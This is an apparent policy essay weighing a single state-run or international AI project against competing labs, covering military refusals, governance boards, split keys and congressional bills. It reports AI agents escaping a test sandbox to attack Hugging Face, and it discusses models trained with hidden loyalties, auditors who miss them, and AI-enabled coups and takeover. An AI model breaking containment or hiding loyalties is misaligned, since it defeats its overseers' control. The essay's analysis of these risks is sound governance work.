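Congress could make nuclear weapons information secret because hardly anyone outside the government needed it, but AI companies sell their products to as many people as possible. Gibbons contrasts these wide sales with "surety", the Defense Department's term for keeping nuclear weapons safe, secure and under positive control. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing in a sealed environment got onto the internet and attacked another company, Hugging Face, to get information for their task. Gibbons concludes that surety is much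 harder to achieve for AI than for nuclear weapons.

This is a good argument for strict security rules, but it would apply equally to a government laboratory. Homeland Security News Wire's *AI Companies Could Learn Safety Lessons from the History of Nuclear Weapons* says that state development made nuclear technology easier to control but did not prevent accidents. Officials would also start with less expertise. The *Mint* column argues that the wartime government understood the science it was paying for, and that no senior part of today's government has shown a similar understanding of what happens inside AI labs.

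### A product that can refuse

A bomb will work for anyone who has the codes, but its operators can refuse to use it. Patel thinks such refusals have prevented some of the worst disasters in history. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged that a warning of incoming American missiles was false and did not pass it on. In 1989 East German border guards declined to shoot at the crowds crossing the Berlin Wall.

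If AI models take over such jobs, their training will largely determine which orders they refuse. The company's staff now decide how to train them, and officials would decide if the state controlled the company. No owner of a bomb factory has had comparable influence over the people who carry out orders. Patel thinks the military would find a model that refuses on its own judgement even more alarming than a supplier that cuts off service, so it has good reason to want control over training. Citizens have equally good reason to worry about a government that can remove every refusal.

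Patel likes Amodei's suggestion for keeping these choices open to criticism. Each company would publish the principles it trains into its models, so that outsiders could compare them and companies could copy the best parts from one another. If there were only one developer, outsiders would have no other company's principles to compare with its own.

### If there were only one developer

Patel agrees that if only one organisation could build robot armies and superhuman hackers, and its lead was so large that it might take over the world, it should not be a private company. Much of his case against Thompson therefore depends on his expectation that AI will stay competitive. This concession doesn't commit him to a state project, because he still objects to government control, but he does not explain who else should be in charge.

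Thompson's prediction becomes more plausible too, because one company would hold all the power that several now share. But the government would lose its only supplier if it destroyed the company, so it would be more likely to replace the company's management or take it over.

Smith's argument hardly changes, since he finds warlords as unacceptable as an emperor. Luckey's principle also stays the same, but it would matter more because a sole developer's refusal would partly determine what the military could do. That is much closer to the corporate control of policy that Luckey fears.

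Ball's objections to threats and arbitrary power would still apply, but his remedy of cancelling the contract would do the Pentagon far more harm. With no competitor to turn to, the Pentagon would have to accept the company's terms, do without the model, or ask Congress for the power to compel the company.

Thompson's argument and Patel's concession apply only if the sole developer has something comparable to a decisive weapon. If the only frontier model mainly wrote software and analysed documents, the Pentagon would be in a weak bargaining position, but the company would not threaten the state's monopoly on force.

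### The dispute over public ownership

Some supporters of public ownership would want it regardless of the number of AI developers. Ackerman calls the ownership of AI a "sovereignty question". He wants the government to use the Defense Production Act to seize the companies without paying their owners. He rejects the approach France took in the 1980s, when it paid heavily for the companies it nationalised. His plan would face limits on seizure in both the Constitution and the Act itself.

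Schneier and Nathan Sanders give a reason that has little to do with weapons. The founders of OpenAI, and then of Anthropic, set out to protect the public from reckless corporate AI development, but Schneier and Sanders think commercial pressure turned both companies into the kind of business their founders had feared. If they are right, replacing one well-meaning chief executive with another would not help for long.

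Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, opposes public ownership in any form. In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he groups outright nationalisation with "soft" versions such as government shareholdings, including Senator Sanders's proposal for a 50 per cent public stake in the large AI companies. Thierer sees markets as a way to discover which ideas work, and expects officials to do worse at choosing companies and technical approaches. He also fears for free speech, because the government would partly own systems that people use to find and share information. He would rely on general taxes and regulations instead.

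Thierer's economic argument is strongest when there are several developers, because state ownership could then stifle competition between them. If one company had already won, there would be less competition to protect, though he could still argue that state ownership would make it harder for a challenger to appear. His concern about speech would be more serious, because people who distrusted the government's model would have no other frontier model to use.

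Hindustan Times' *The Socialist Temptation of Sam Altman*, an opinion piece, predicts that politicians will use even a partial stake for their own purposes. France used its shares in the carmaker Renault to prevent plant closures, and the Trump administration used its veto at U.S. Steel to keep an Illinois plant open. A government with half the shares of an AI company could probably put similar pressure on the company's usage policy. One administration might vote to remove the limits on military use and the next might restore them.

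## How a single project would concentrate power

A new administration can undo its predecessor's decisions about military AI only if voters can still remove the old one. Some researchers fear that whoever controlled the country's only frontier model could take that power away from voters. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson work at Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to very advanced AI. In its *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), they ask what would change if the United States merged its AGI projects or shut down all but the leading one. They call it a rough research note and last updated it in March 2025, so the events of 2026 provide a partial check on its premises.

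Hadshar and Davidson expect centralisation to concentrate power by removing the project's rivals, reducing everyone else's access to advanced AI, and tying the project more closely to the executive branch.

### The loss of rivals

When several companies build frontier models, each employs people who could recognise a competitor's misconduct and would gain from exposing it. After a merger, those people would all work for the same organisation. Competition also gives a company some reason to show that its models serve the public, not just the company, because customers who doubt this can switch to a competitor.

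Both effects were visible in March 2026. The head of a competing lab criticized the safeguards in OpenAI's Pentagon contract, and some of OpenAI's customers switched to Claude. If OpenAI had been the sole developer, no competing lab could have criticized the safeguards, and customers would have had no other frontier model to switch to.

But OpenAI had announced that contract itself. A rival would find it much harder to discover something a lab was hiding, especially in classified work. Employees, journalists and government testers also expose problems, and they would still scrutinize a single project. Its employees would probably disclose less, though, because those who needed security clearances would risk prosecution for talking.

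### Less access for everyone else

Competing companies have a strong incentive to sell better models sooner, to more people and at lower prices. A single project would want revenue too, but it could sell an older model at a high price and keep the best one for itself. A company that tried this today would lose customers to whichever rival released its best model first. Hadshar and Davidson are thinking of systems far more capable than today's chatbots, so they expect people without access to lose a lot of influence over their own lives and over politics.

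Most countries are already in a weak position. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), the United States and China control about 90 per cent of the computing power for frontier AI and produce all fifty of the top-ranked models. Almost every other state uses frontier AI over the internet, and a foreign government can cut off that access while attackers keep models that are nearly as good.

The export-control order of June 2026 only partly supports the premise about competition. Foreign users who lost access to Fable 5 could still use GPT-5.5, an alternative they would not have had if Anthropic had been the only developer. But the order showed that a government can reduce access even when several companies are competing for customers.

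Domestic access to the project's models also matters for control of the military. Members of Congress, judges and reporters will increasingly rely on AI to investigate the armed forces. If the military had the project's best model and these investigators had one from two years earlier, they would be less able to check what officials told them.

### Closer ties to the president

Hadshar and Davidson expect AGI developers to work closely with the US government, no matter how many developers there are. They also point out that the government's attention is limited, since there is only one president. With fewer projects, each would get more of that attention and gain access to the government's other resources. Each project and the government would then become less independent of each other.

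The claim about attention looks weak after 2026. The president personally ordered agencies to stop using one company's products, and White House offices asked another company to restrict a model before its release. Officials evidently had time to deal with three or four companies, so cutting the number from three to one might not make much difference.

A better reason for concern is that a single project might not be independent of the government. When the White House dealt with Anthropic and OpenAI separately, the two companies gave different answers, and a court heard Anthropic's complaint. If officials appointed the project's managers and approved its budget, there might be no disagreement for a court to hear. The R Street Institute argues that government control in general leads firms to concentrate on pleasing politicians. That can happen with several firms too, but at least one of them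 may decide it has more to gain from its other customers.

### Racing at home and with China

Centralisation would also reduce the pressure to hurry and skimp on safety, because a single project would have no domestic competitor to beat. Hadshar and Davidson think this benefit may be smaller than it looks. Teams inside the project could still race one another, and regulation could slow competing companies without merging them. Companies might also compete to be the safest, by publishing safety research or scrutinising one another's systems. The evidence for this is mixed so far. Even Anthropic, which markets itself on safety, loosened its policy on delaying dangerous models in February 2026.

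The effect on the race with China is much harder to predict. A merged project could pool the country's chips and move faster. That might reduce the pressure to race, because a country with a long lead can pause when its systems become dangerous and still stay ahead. But bureaucracy and the loss of competing ideas could slow the project. China might also respond by centralising its own development or by trying to disrupt America's, for instance with a blockade of Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made.

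The American lead could shrink even if centralisation sped up American development. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the United States would reach AGI in 24 months and China in 30. If a merger cut the American time to 20 months and China's response cut its own to 25, both countries would have saved a sixth of their time, but the American lead would have fallen from six months to five. The lead would grow only if centralisation saved the United States more months than China saved by responding.

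A longer lead would also help only if the government was willing to use it to be cautious. Politicians who had created the project to beat China might find it very hard to order a pause. According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), one of the usual assumptions behind racing is that some other country is already racing or soon will be. An American crash programme could make that assumption true.

### Theft of the model

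Hadshar and Davidson think a single project would be harder to steal from, because it would have fewer security systems that could fail, a larger budget and the government's best protection. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) likewise says a national project may be the most secure kind, since it can apply strict standards to its staff, buildings and networks. It ranks a project shared among American allies between a national project and a private company for security.

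A single project also has an advantage against theft, because a thief who wants a frontier model has to succeed at only one lab. If a single project had a 50 per cent chance of losing its weights, three equally capable labs would be as safe only if each one's risk was below about 21 per cent (assuming the risks are independent). Splitting the thief's effort among three labs would lower the risk to each, but perhaps not by that much.

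A single project would be a more tempting target than separate labs. Chinese leaders would infer from its creation that Washington considered AGI decisive, so they might attack earlier and with more resources. The project might also employ more people than the labs it replaced, which would give spies more potential recruits. For example, three labs of 100 people each might become a crash programme of 1,000. Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project despite its heavy security.

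According to the note, centralisation would probably protect better against theft by terrorists and minor states than against theft by China, which has the skill and motive to keep trying. Theft is particularly harmful to a military that relies on one model, because an enemy could study the stolen copy for weaknesses shared by all the military's AI systems.

### The verdict and its uncertainty

Hadshar and Davidson conclude that centralisation is "probably net bad" because it would concentrate power. They stress that this is a best guess, and that no one should be very confident that centralising would be good. They also think that how well projects are run matters more than the number of projects.

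They say they would change their minds if the government could not protect several labs at once, or if regulation could not restrain competition between them. They would also reconsider if China lacked the chips to respond, or if someone designed a single project that shared its models widely and could not ignore the limits on its power. They have seen no convincing design for such a project, and they point out that those limits would depend on policy, which officials can reverse more easily than a company can escape competition.

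Their verdict also depends on how they weigh the danger of concentrated power against the danger of misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend. They put the chance of a catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10 per cent. A reader who puts it at 50 per cent could accept everything they say about power and still want a single project, if it would make that catastrophe much less likely.

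Hadshar and Davidson don't think centralisation is inevitable, though some people do and therefore skip the comparison. Rising costs will push some developers out, but the market can support at least two if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to build. Hadshar and Davidson also think the government could get what it needs for national security through contracts and partnerships, without a merger.

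### Soldiers and officials who refuse

The worst outcome they consider is that a small group uses the project to take permanent control of the country. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) explains how this could happen. The paper concerns AI that outperforms the best human experts at weapons design, strategy and cyberattack, and much of it also assumes that armies and governments have given AI many of the jobs people now do. Neither condition was met when the paper came out, and the second is still a long way off.

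Even dictators need other people to fight, administer and work for them, and those people can refuse. According to Forethought, there were more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, but they are rare in mature democracies, because soldiers there are loyal to democratic institutions and expect their colleagues to be loyal too.

An official who refuses an order can restrain a ruler even if someone else carries it out. In October 1973 President Nixon ordered his attorney general, Elliot Richardson, to dismiss the Watergate special prosecutor. Richardson resigned instead, and his deputy also refused. The next official in line, Robert Bork, carried out the order, but the outcry forced Nixon to accept a new prosecutor, and he resigned the following August. If an AI official had held Richardson's post and followed the order, it would have raised no alarm.

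A military could build an army that would serve a dictator without anyone intending it. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a military under pressure from a foreign rival buys robots to replace soldiers. Its commander in chief insists that they obey him, and the developers train them to follow both the law and his orders without specifying which takes priority. The robots then obey his illegal orders in at least some situations. A coup would not require replacing the whole army with robots, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions where the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

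A developer could refuse to build a system like that, or train its model to reject illegal orders. This safeguard would largely disappear under a single state-run project, because the officials who wanted obedience would also supervise the training. A single private developer could still refuse, so centralisation removes the safeguard only to the extent that the state controls the project.

Buying from several suppliers offers a different kind of protection. If a president got the refusals removed from one company's model, systems running on other models might still refuse an illegal order. With one supplier, a single change could affect the entire automated force.

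### Hidden loyalties

A model could also appear to follow the law while secretly working for one person. Forethought thinks the leaders of AI projects are the people most likely to arrange this. Once AI systems do most of the research, a chief executive could tell them to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation of models. That generation would pass the loyalty on to its successors, and the military would eventually buy one of those models. Few employees would be in a position to notice.

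*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* reports that people can already train simple secret loyalties into open-weight models, and that auditors who can only question the model can miss them. It also mentions a commercial frontier model that systematically consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. This is far less serious than a coup, and outsiders noticed it, but it shows that a model can favour one person without telling its users.

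Governments have growing reason to worry about this. According to *AI Integrity*, a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, over 60 per cent of US federal employees use AI every day. Agencies are also introducing it into intelligence analysis and military operations.

Forethought argues that a single project would make hidden loyalties in AI models harder to find, because nobody outside it would understand its methods well enough to inspect its models. The project would have to audit itself, possibly with AI systems that shared those loyalties. If several projects were at a similar level, their systems could monitor one another.

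A second developer would give the military someone able to inspect the first developer's models, but the military would still have to make the first developer open its files. Policy Gradients' *Conflict of Interest* describes an experiment in which researchers planted a hidden goal in a model and asked teams of auditors to find it. The teams with access to the weights and training data succeeded, but the team that could only question the model failed. Frontier companies do not normally give competitors access to their weights and training data.

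### Exclusive access

Even without robots or hidden loyalties, a few people could gain power by keeping the best AI to themselves. Forethought estimates that by 2030 an AI company could afford to run millions or even billions of copies of a human-level system, if the systems were as efficient as the human brain. Whoever controlled these copies could put more work into cyberattacks, weapons research or political strategy than everyone else combined.

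There are legitimate reasons to restrict access to a dangerous model, as there were with Mythos Preview, and this makes concentration of power harder to prevent. But it matters a great deal who the few people with access are and who oversees them. When there are several developers, another company usually builds a comparable model within months, as OpenAI did after Mythos, but a single project could stay ahead for years, and its leaders might hide the size of their lead.

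For the military, the worst case is an official who can break into its systems. If one project's AI had designed most of those systems, many of them might have the same flaws, and one attack could disable some and take over others. The soldiers defending the networks would have weaker tools than the attacker. Cyber defence might therefore need the project's best model more urgently than any combat unit would.

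### Several labs under one government

Having several companies offers little protection if they all do what the government asks. Kalash (2026) argues in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* that nationalisation usually begins with measures such as share purchases, subsidies, export controls and government contracts that companies come to depend on, rather than with a seizure. Washington had used or threatened several of these by the end of 2026. The Pentagon had also signed agreements with other leading labs on its own terms, so having a choice of suppliers did not prevent any military use those terms allowed.

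Competition makes refusal less likely to stop an abuse but makes exposure more likely. Suppose each developer has an even chance of refusing to help with some abuse. A single developer would block it half the time, but three would block it only if all of them refused, which happens one time in eight. Suppose also that each developer asked to help has an even chance of telling the public. A single developer would reveal the abuse half the time, and at least one of three would reveal it seven times in eight.

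Those figures assume that the companies decide independently. If the same threat makes them all give in and keep quiet, three developers are no better than one at exposing the abuse. In 2026 the companies' behavior fell between these two cases. Anthropic rejected terms that OpenAI accepted, and its refusal led to a public dispute and a court case over those terms. But both companies later accepted limits on their releases.

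This reply weakens the case for competition but doesn't show that centralisation is harmless. A state that already influences every lab would gain less from merging them, but the merger would still remove the one company that might say no in public.

### Racing and loss of control

People who worry most about misaligned AI may see each additional project as another chance of disaster. If each project independently has a 5 per cent chance of producing an AI that nobody can control, the chance that at least one of three projects does so is about 14 per cent. A single project would then be safer than three if its own risk was below that.

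This reasoning assumes that one failure is enough to cause disaster. If one success could prevent disaster, having several projects would be an advantage. Suppose each project has a 40 per cent chance of finding a reliable way to control advanced AI and would share the method. With three projects, the chance that at least one succeeds is 78 per cent. Which calculation is more relevant depends on whether well-behaved AI systems could contain a dangerous one, and on whether a company would give such a valuable method to its competitors.

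Barnett and Scher worry far more about misaligned AI than Hadshar and Davidson do, but they don't expect an American national project to solve the problem. They rate the risk of losing control as equally high under such a project and under today's lightly regulated companies. They think the project would lower only the risk of misuse, and would make war and a lasting bad regime more likely. They expect it to rush, because its purpose would be to win. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) argues that private companies may be unable to make very powerful AI safe, but warns that a careless central project could do more harm than the present arrangement.

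The two dangers can also make each other worse. A commenter in *AI-enabled coups* points out that someone who seized power with AI would have to trust it and could not easily use other people to control it. If the AI had goals of its own, it could then take power for itself. A project that made a coup easier might therefore increase the risk of an AI takeover, which it was meant to reduce.

### The power of the companies

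Even without centralisation, power would not be widely shared. Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan* calls the concentration of wealth and control among technology oligarchs the most urgent risk from AI. Forethought says that executives or officials could seize power even if several companies had similar models. In one of its scenarios, a chief executive uses AI to build a huge robotics business. When the government tries to break the company up, he or she has the robots make an army of small drones.

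A later note, Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), considers what would happen if AI progress became so fast that the first project to build AGI could dominate the world. It argues that a government would then be better in charge than a company, because a company's rules for dealing with shareholders were not meant to govern political power. It also argues that the state would probably step in if a private company got that far, since the state can monitor the company and has far more force. A hurried arrangement would probably be worse than one officials had planned.

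The 2026 note is compatible with the earlier one because they address different questions. Hadshar and Davidson compared one project with several, while the 2026 note assumes that one project has won and considers who should run it. Its conclusions are tentative, and it favors a coalition of democracies over a single government. Someone could consistently want several developers for as long as possible and public control if only one remained.

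### Slowing down or stopping

A government that decided AI had become too dangerous could stop a single project with one order. With several companies, officials would have to inspect each one, and any of them might challenge the order in court. When the NSA wanted cryptography research paused, it had to ask at least two companies. Barnett and Scher accept that centralisation might make it easier to slow or halt American development, and that a national project could turn to building the technology needed to enforce a halt.

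The ability to stop a project matters little if the people in charge don't want to use it. The Manhattan Project had one director and one source of money, and it still continued after Germany's defeat. An AI project that gave the military an advantage would have powerful supporters too. A single point of control would let a president speed up the project with one order, as well as halt it.

### Evidence that would help decide

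Some of these disagreements are factual and could be tested. To compare protection against theft, the government could hire teams to attack the leading labs and its own most secure programmes, and measure how often they got in. If labs with government help kept attackers out about as often as the secret programmes did, the security argument for a merger would be much weaker. If they did far worse, Hadshar and Davidson would lose one of their main premises.

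China's response would become clearer if the United States took even small steps towards centralisation. Analysts could watch whether Beijing combined its labs, moved chips to one of them or increased its spying. They would have to compare this with what China was already doing, since it might centralise for its own reasons.

Researchers could test whether rivals are useful watchdogs by collecting cases of misconduct and dangerous behaviour at AI companies and recording who discovered each one. If employees, journalists and government testers found nearly all of them, losing the rivals would weaken oversight less than the argument assumes. Researchers could also give a competitor's staff full access to a model with a planted loyalty and see whether they detected the loyalty more often than the developer's own auditors did.

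The labs' independence from the government is easier to observe, at least when the government's demands become public. It would be informative to compare every lab's answer to the same demand, including answers given in secret and disclosed later. Identical answers would suggest that the labs' independence was mostly formal.

Tests could narrow the range of plausible estimates for how likely a coup or a loss of control is, but they couldn't settle the question, because neither has happened with advanced AI. If military models reliably refused illegal orders even when an official with the right credentials insisted, the danger from obedient machines would look smaller. If they obeyed such orders whenever someone claimed presidential authority, it would be unwise to let one project supply all of them.

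## Whether a single project could be held to account

People who design single AI projects usually accept that a project's leaders could misuse it, so they propose boards, votes, inspections and shared keys. One test of these safeguards is what each would do if the president ordered a use of the model that the law forbids or does not address.

The United States has had a similar case without advanced AI. After the September 11 attacks, President George W. Bush had the NSA intercept some Americans' international calls and emails without the warrants that a 1978 law appeared to require. Only a few members of Congress knew. In 2004 senior Justice Department officials refused to certify the programme as lawful. Bush renewed it without their approval, and agreed to change part of it only when they were about to resign. The *New York Times* revealed the programme to the public in December 2005,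 and in 2008 Congress passed a law that allowed much of what the NSA had been doing.

A single AI project might have far fewer officials whose resignations would worry a president. Suppose the president orders it to run its best model over Americans' private messages without the warrants the law requires. Or suppose he orders it to identify protest organisers from data that agencies have bought from commercial brokers, which no law clearly addresses. In both cases it matters who would find out, who could refuse, and who could reverse the order.

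### A safety board inside a state project

In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) imagines that the US government has already brought AGI development under its direct control, and takes no position on whether it should. Congress would give a civilian board of technical experts binding power over the training of larger models and over how the project uses a new model in its own research. Minor decisions would need a simple majority and the most consequential ones a supermajority. The board would have the same access to data centres, information and staff as the contractors on site.

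The staff would have some power too. Any technician could halt a training run, but a halt of more than an hour would need approval from more senior people and eventually the board. An employee who thought the project was doing something dangerous could use a dissent channel like the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's, where three people, ideally from outside the employee's chain of command, review the complaint. Someone else could present the case to keep the employee anonymous. A special inspector general could audit the whole project.

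The board would probably hear about both of the president's orders, because it has to vote before a model gets access to new systems or data. But it would vote only on whether the step was technically safe, so if the model could search the messages reliably, the board would have little ground for refusing. Hastings-Woodhouse keeps strategic decisions away from the board so that it does not become too powerful, and treats the wider danger of concentrated power as outside the paper's scope.

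Employees would find it easier to object to reading messages, which is illegal, than to searching purchased data. Dissent channels of this kind mostly handle technical disagreements. The contractor protection that Hastings-Woodhouse discusses covers reports of a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety", which doesn't describe surveillance well. The inspector general could demand records and report to Congress but could not cancel the order. The paper recommends an emergency plan for an "internal coup", using shutdowns or military intervention. That might work against a rogue manager but is less likely to work against the president, who commands the military.

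The president would also nominate the board. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which has up to five members, confirmed by the Senate, with no more than three from one party. That board can only make recommendations, so the closest model for a board with binding powers is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. President Trump dismissed one of that commission's members, Christopher Hanson, in June 2025. He had also dismissed about 17 inspectors general in one night that January. A judge later ruled that the inspectors general had been dismissed unlawfully but did not reinstate the eight who sued. A board member who expected the same treatment might hesitate to vote against the president.

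### An alliance led by the United States

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes a partnership between the US government, allied governments and the leading companies, loosely modelled on the F-35 fighter programme. The members would share the cost. The main computing clusters would be in the United States, and American agencies would be in charge of security.

The US government would make the decisions after consulting its partners, who would have no vote but could leave. The paper considers giving every state a veto, or voting by majority or by financial contribution, but predicts that Washington would reject all three because they could lead to deadlock or to allies outvoting the United States. Partners could use the model over the internet, or licensed companies and agencies in each country could receive the weights. The paper compares this to a central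 plant that sends enriched uranium to power stations. An international agency could inspect the project and the licence holders to make sure nobody copied the weights or gave the model dangerous new abilities.

The paper ranks this arrangement as less prone to misuse than a private company or a purely national project. It argues that several countries would debate the programme in public, and that American leaders would have to explain themselves to partners whose money and chips they needed.

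The president's two orders show a weakness in that reasoning. Allies would have to know when a large training run was due and what data it would use, but they might never learn what American agencies did with the finished model on American computers. If they did find out, they could not reverse the order. They could refuse to contribute more chips, researchers or electricity, but that would harm the next model and leave the current one running. The paper notes that the East Asian allies depend on the United States for defence against China, so they might not want to leave over how Washington treats its own citizens.

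The paper also claims that China would worry less about a surprise attack from a joint project, because American leaders would struggle to persuade allies and companies in secret. This claim has the same weakness, since American leaders don't need to persuade the allies if the allies have no vote. Licensed copies of the weights would help a little, because an ally that already had the model could criticise Washington without immediately losing access.

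### One project for base models

Under another proposal, the single project would do much less. It would produce base models through pre-training, the long and expensive first stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. It would also test base models for catastrophic risks and build the AI agents it needed for its own research, but the law would forbid it to do anything else. More than five competing companies would adapt the base model, turn it into products, sell access and check the safety of particular uses.

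The proposed single project would stop American companies from racing each other to train bigger models while keeping some competition between suppliers. The project could not charge monopoly prices to the public or use its own products to influence opinion. The proposal calls for close monitoring but doesn't specify who would own the project, who would vote on its decisions or who would monitor it.

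If the president took his orders to the companies, the orders would probably not stay secret. Six companies that decided independently would be even more likely than three to expose an abuse, but even less likely to all refuse to help with it.

But the president could give an order directly to the project, which would have the weights, the computers and staff who knew how to train agents. It would also have the least restrained version of the model, because training a model to refuse requests usually comes after pre-training. The companies might never hear about the order. The only obstacles would be the legal ban on other activities and whoever enforced it. If a company refused the government, the project could also punish it by delivering new base models late, unless the law required the project to treat every company equally.

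### CERN and Intelsat

CERN would pass the test easily. Each member state has one vote on its council, and its founding treaty excludes work for military requirements and obliges CERN to make its results generally available. An order for secret surveillance would violate the treaty, and scientists from many countries could notice it.

Those rules would be hard to copy for AI. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* argues that CERN works because particle physics has few military uses, so rival countries can take part. A frontier model is a strategic asset, and publishing it would give it to everyone. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) adds that AGI's main uses will probably be commercial. It presents Intelsat, an international organisation that ran communications satellites, as a better model.

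Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) turns this into a draft treaty. The proposal is tentative, and the paper acknowledges that many of its details are probably wrong. The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea, Germany and the Netherlands. They would contract the work out to one or more companies and forbid frontier training elsewhere in their territory. Votes would be proportional to ownership. The United States would own 52 per cent and the other founders 15 per cent between them. Another 10 per cent would go to countries that agreed not to train frontier models, and other countries and companies could buy the remaining 23 per cent.

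Most questions would need only a simple majority, so the United States, with 52 per cent of the shares, could settle them alone. Major decisions, such as choosing the company, releasing a model or changing the principles that the model is trained to follow, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. Companies could buy up to 23 per cent of the shares but couldn't vote. If they bought the full 23 per cent, the United States would hold 52 of the 77 per cent that carried votes. That would give it 67.5 per cent of the votes, just over two-thirds. The main restraint on the United States would therefore be the rule about founders, which would require it to win over five of the other eight.

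Under these rules, the president could not openly have the model's refusals removed, since that would change its principles. If the model already complied with requests to search bought data, American agencies could perhaps use it that way without a vote, because the treaty requires a special majority for releasing a model but not for each later use. The draft includes a commitment not to use AI to "persecute people on its own soil", which might cover a search for protest organisers. But enforcing the treaty also requires a special majority, and the United States has enough votes to block it.

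The allies' best protection would be physical. Half of the computing power would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches for the data centres. If technically possible, the project would encrypt the weights and divide them among the founders, so that six would have to agree before anyone could decrypt them. An ally could shut the model down to stop an illegal search, but only if it had discovered the surveillance. The same switch could also stop a military system during a war, and a spy in any of the nine governments might be able to use it.

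### The commitment problem

All these designs rely on rules that the project accepts while it is weak. At first it needs money from Congress, chips from allies and researchers who could work elsewhere. Later its own AI may do most of the research and guard the country's networks. Congress, allies and researchers may then have little left to withhold if the project's leaders break the rules. This is a commitment problem. The leaders may be sincere when they promise to follow the rules, but nobody can be sure they will still want to once they can safely break them.

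Suppose that breaking a rule gains the project's leaders G. Others notice with probability q and can then impose a loss L. Leaders who care only about gains and losses will keep the rule if

q × L > G

Early on, G might be 10, q 0.5 and L 60. Breaking the rule would then bring a gain of 10 and an average loss of 30, so they follow it. Five years later, with the wording of the rule unchanged, a better model might have raised G to 40, while the project's independence has cut L to 20. The gain from breaking the rule would now be 40, and the average loss only 10.

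A project with enough allies in government can have its oversight board abolished, but it can't remove competition that way, because rivals don't need its consent to exist. They keep hiring its staff and selling to its customers even if its leaders object. Competition may still end if one company pulls far ahead or the state merges all the companies. A government can also put the same pressure on every company at once.

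The argument is wrong if it means that powerful people never obey rules. Presidents who lose elections leave office even though they command the armed forces, largely because they expect officers and officials to refuse to help them stay. The United States had most of the votes when Intelsat began in 1964, but accepted a minority share under the permanent rules of the 1970s. However, satellites did not help the United States ignore its partners, and a president who tries to stay in office needs thousands of people to cooperate. An advanced AI project could greatly reduce the number of people its leaders need.

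Legal rules can also weaken without anyone breaking them. The civilian commission that Congress created in 1946 gradually lost custody of the country's nuclear weapons through orders that the law allowed. Forethought's draft treaty has a similar problem because it is an interim agreement, and the permanent one may come as late as five years after the project develops AGI. Members would then negotiate the permanent rules when the United States needed their help least.

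### Splitting up control

The defenders would keep L from getting small by having separate bodies hold the keys, staff, computers and legal authority, so that the project's leaders can't do much unless several of those bodies cooperate. Forethought would divide the weights and data centres between countries. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* describes chips that start a large training run only after every party has approved it with a cryptographic key. Hastings-Woodhouse would separate the people who estimate the project's risks from those who manage them. Hastings-Woodhouse would also put the people who track foreign AI programmes in a different body from the developers, because developers have a reason to exaggerate China's progress.

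How well split control works depends on how well each body resists pressure. In Forethought's design, the United States needs five of eight allies to agree before it can decrypt the weights. If each ally independently has a 20 per cent chance of giving in, the chance that at least five do is about 1 per cent. That rises to about 36 per cent if each has a 50 per cent chance, and to about 94 per cent if each has an 80 per cent chance, which is worse than relying on a single ally. If one threat, such as the withdrawal of American troops, works on all of them together, eight allies protect the keys no better than one.

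Dividing the weights protects a stored copy much better than a working one, because a computer normally has to decrypt the weights to run the model. American officials who seized a data centre in Virginia would have a running model unless the chips kept the weights hidden or an ally used its kill switch in time. Keys that restrict new training runs would not stop anyone from using a model that was already trained.

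Splitting control also makes a project slower, and its leaders would face constant pressure to make exceptions for emergencies. In the 1950s President Eisenhower approved automatic transfers of nuclear weapons to the military for that reason. A rule that gives all the keys to the president when an attack seems imminent may be militarily necessary, but a president who wanted to misuse the model could then bypass the safeguards by declaring an emergency.

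### Three proposals in Congress

In late 2026 there was no single project for Congress to oversee, but members had put forward three broad proposals for regulating frontier developers. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None had become law by early December.

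Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. The bill would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported in September that the bill was still waiting for a committee hearing. Trahan has since revised it, and Obernolte is not a formal sponsor of the new version.

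The July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), defines a catastrophic risk as one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. It excludes any risk from "lawful activity of the Federal Government". Searching bought data would be exempt because no law forbids it. Reading messages without warrants would not be exempt, but it would fall outside the definition because it injures nobody and destroys nothing. An unlawful attack by autonomous weapons might qualify, but the government's own lawyers would probably be the first to decide whether it was unlawful.

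A state-run project might also escape the July bill's main duties. The bill requires safety plans and audits from developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. It requires assessments by licensed outside organisations only for developers above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. A public agency could spend far more than that and have no revenue. A company that ran the project under contract would be easier to cover.

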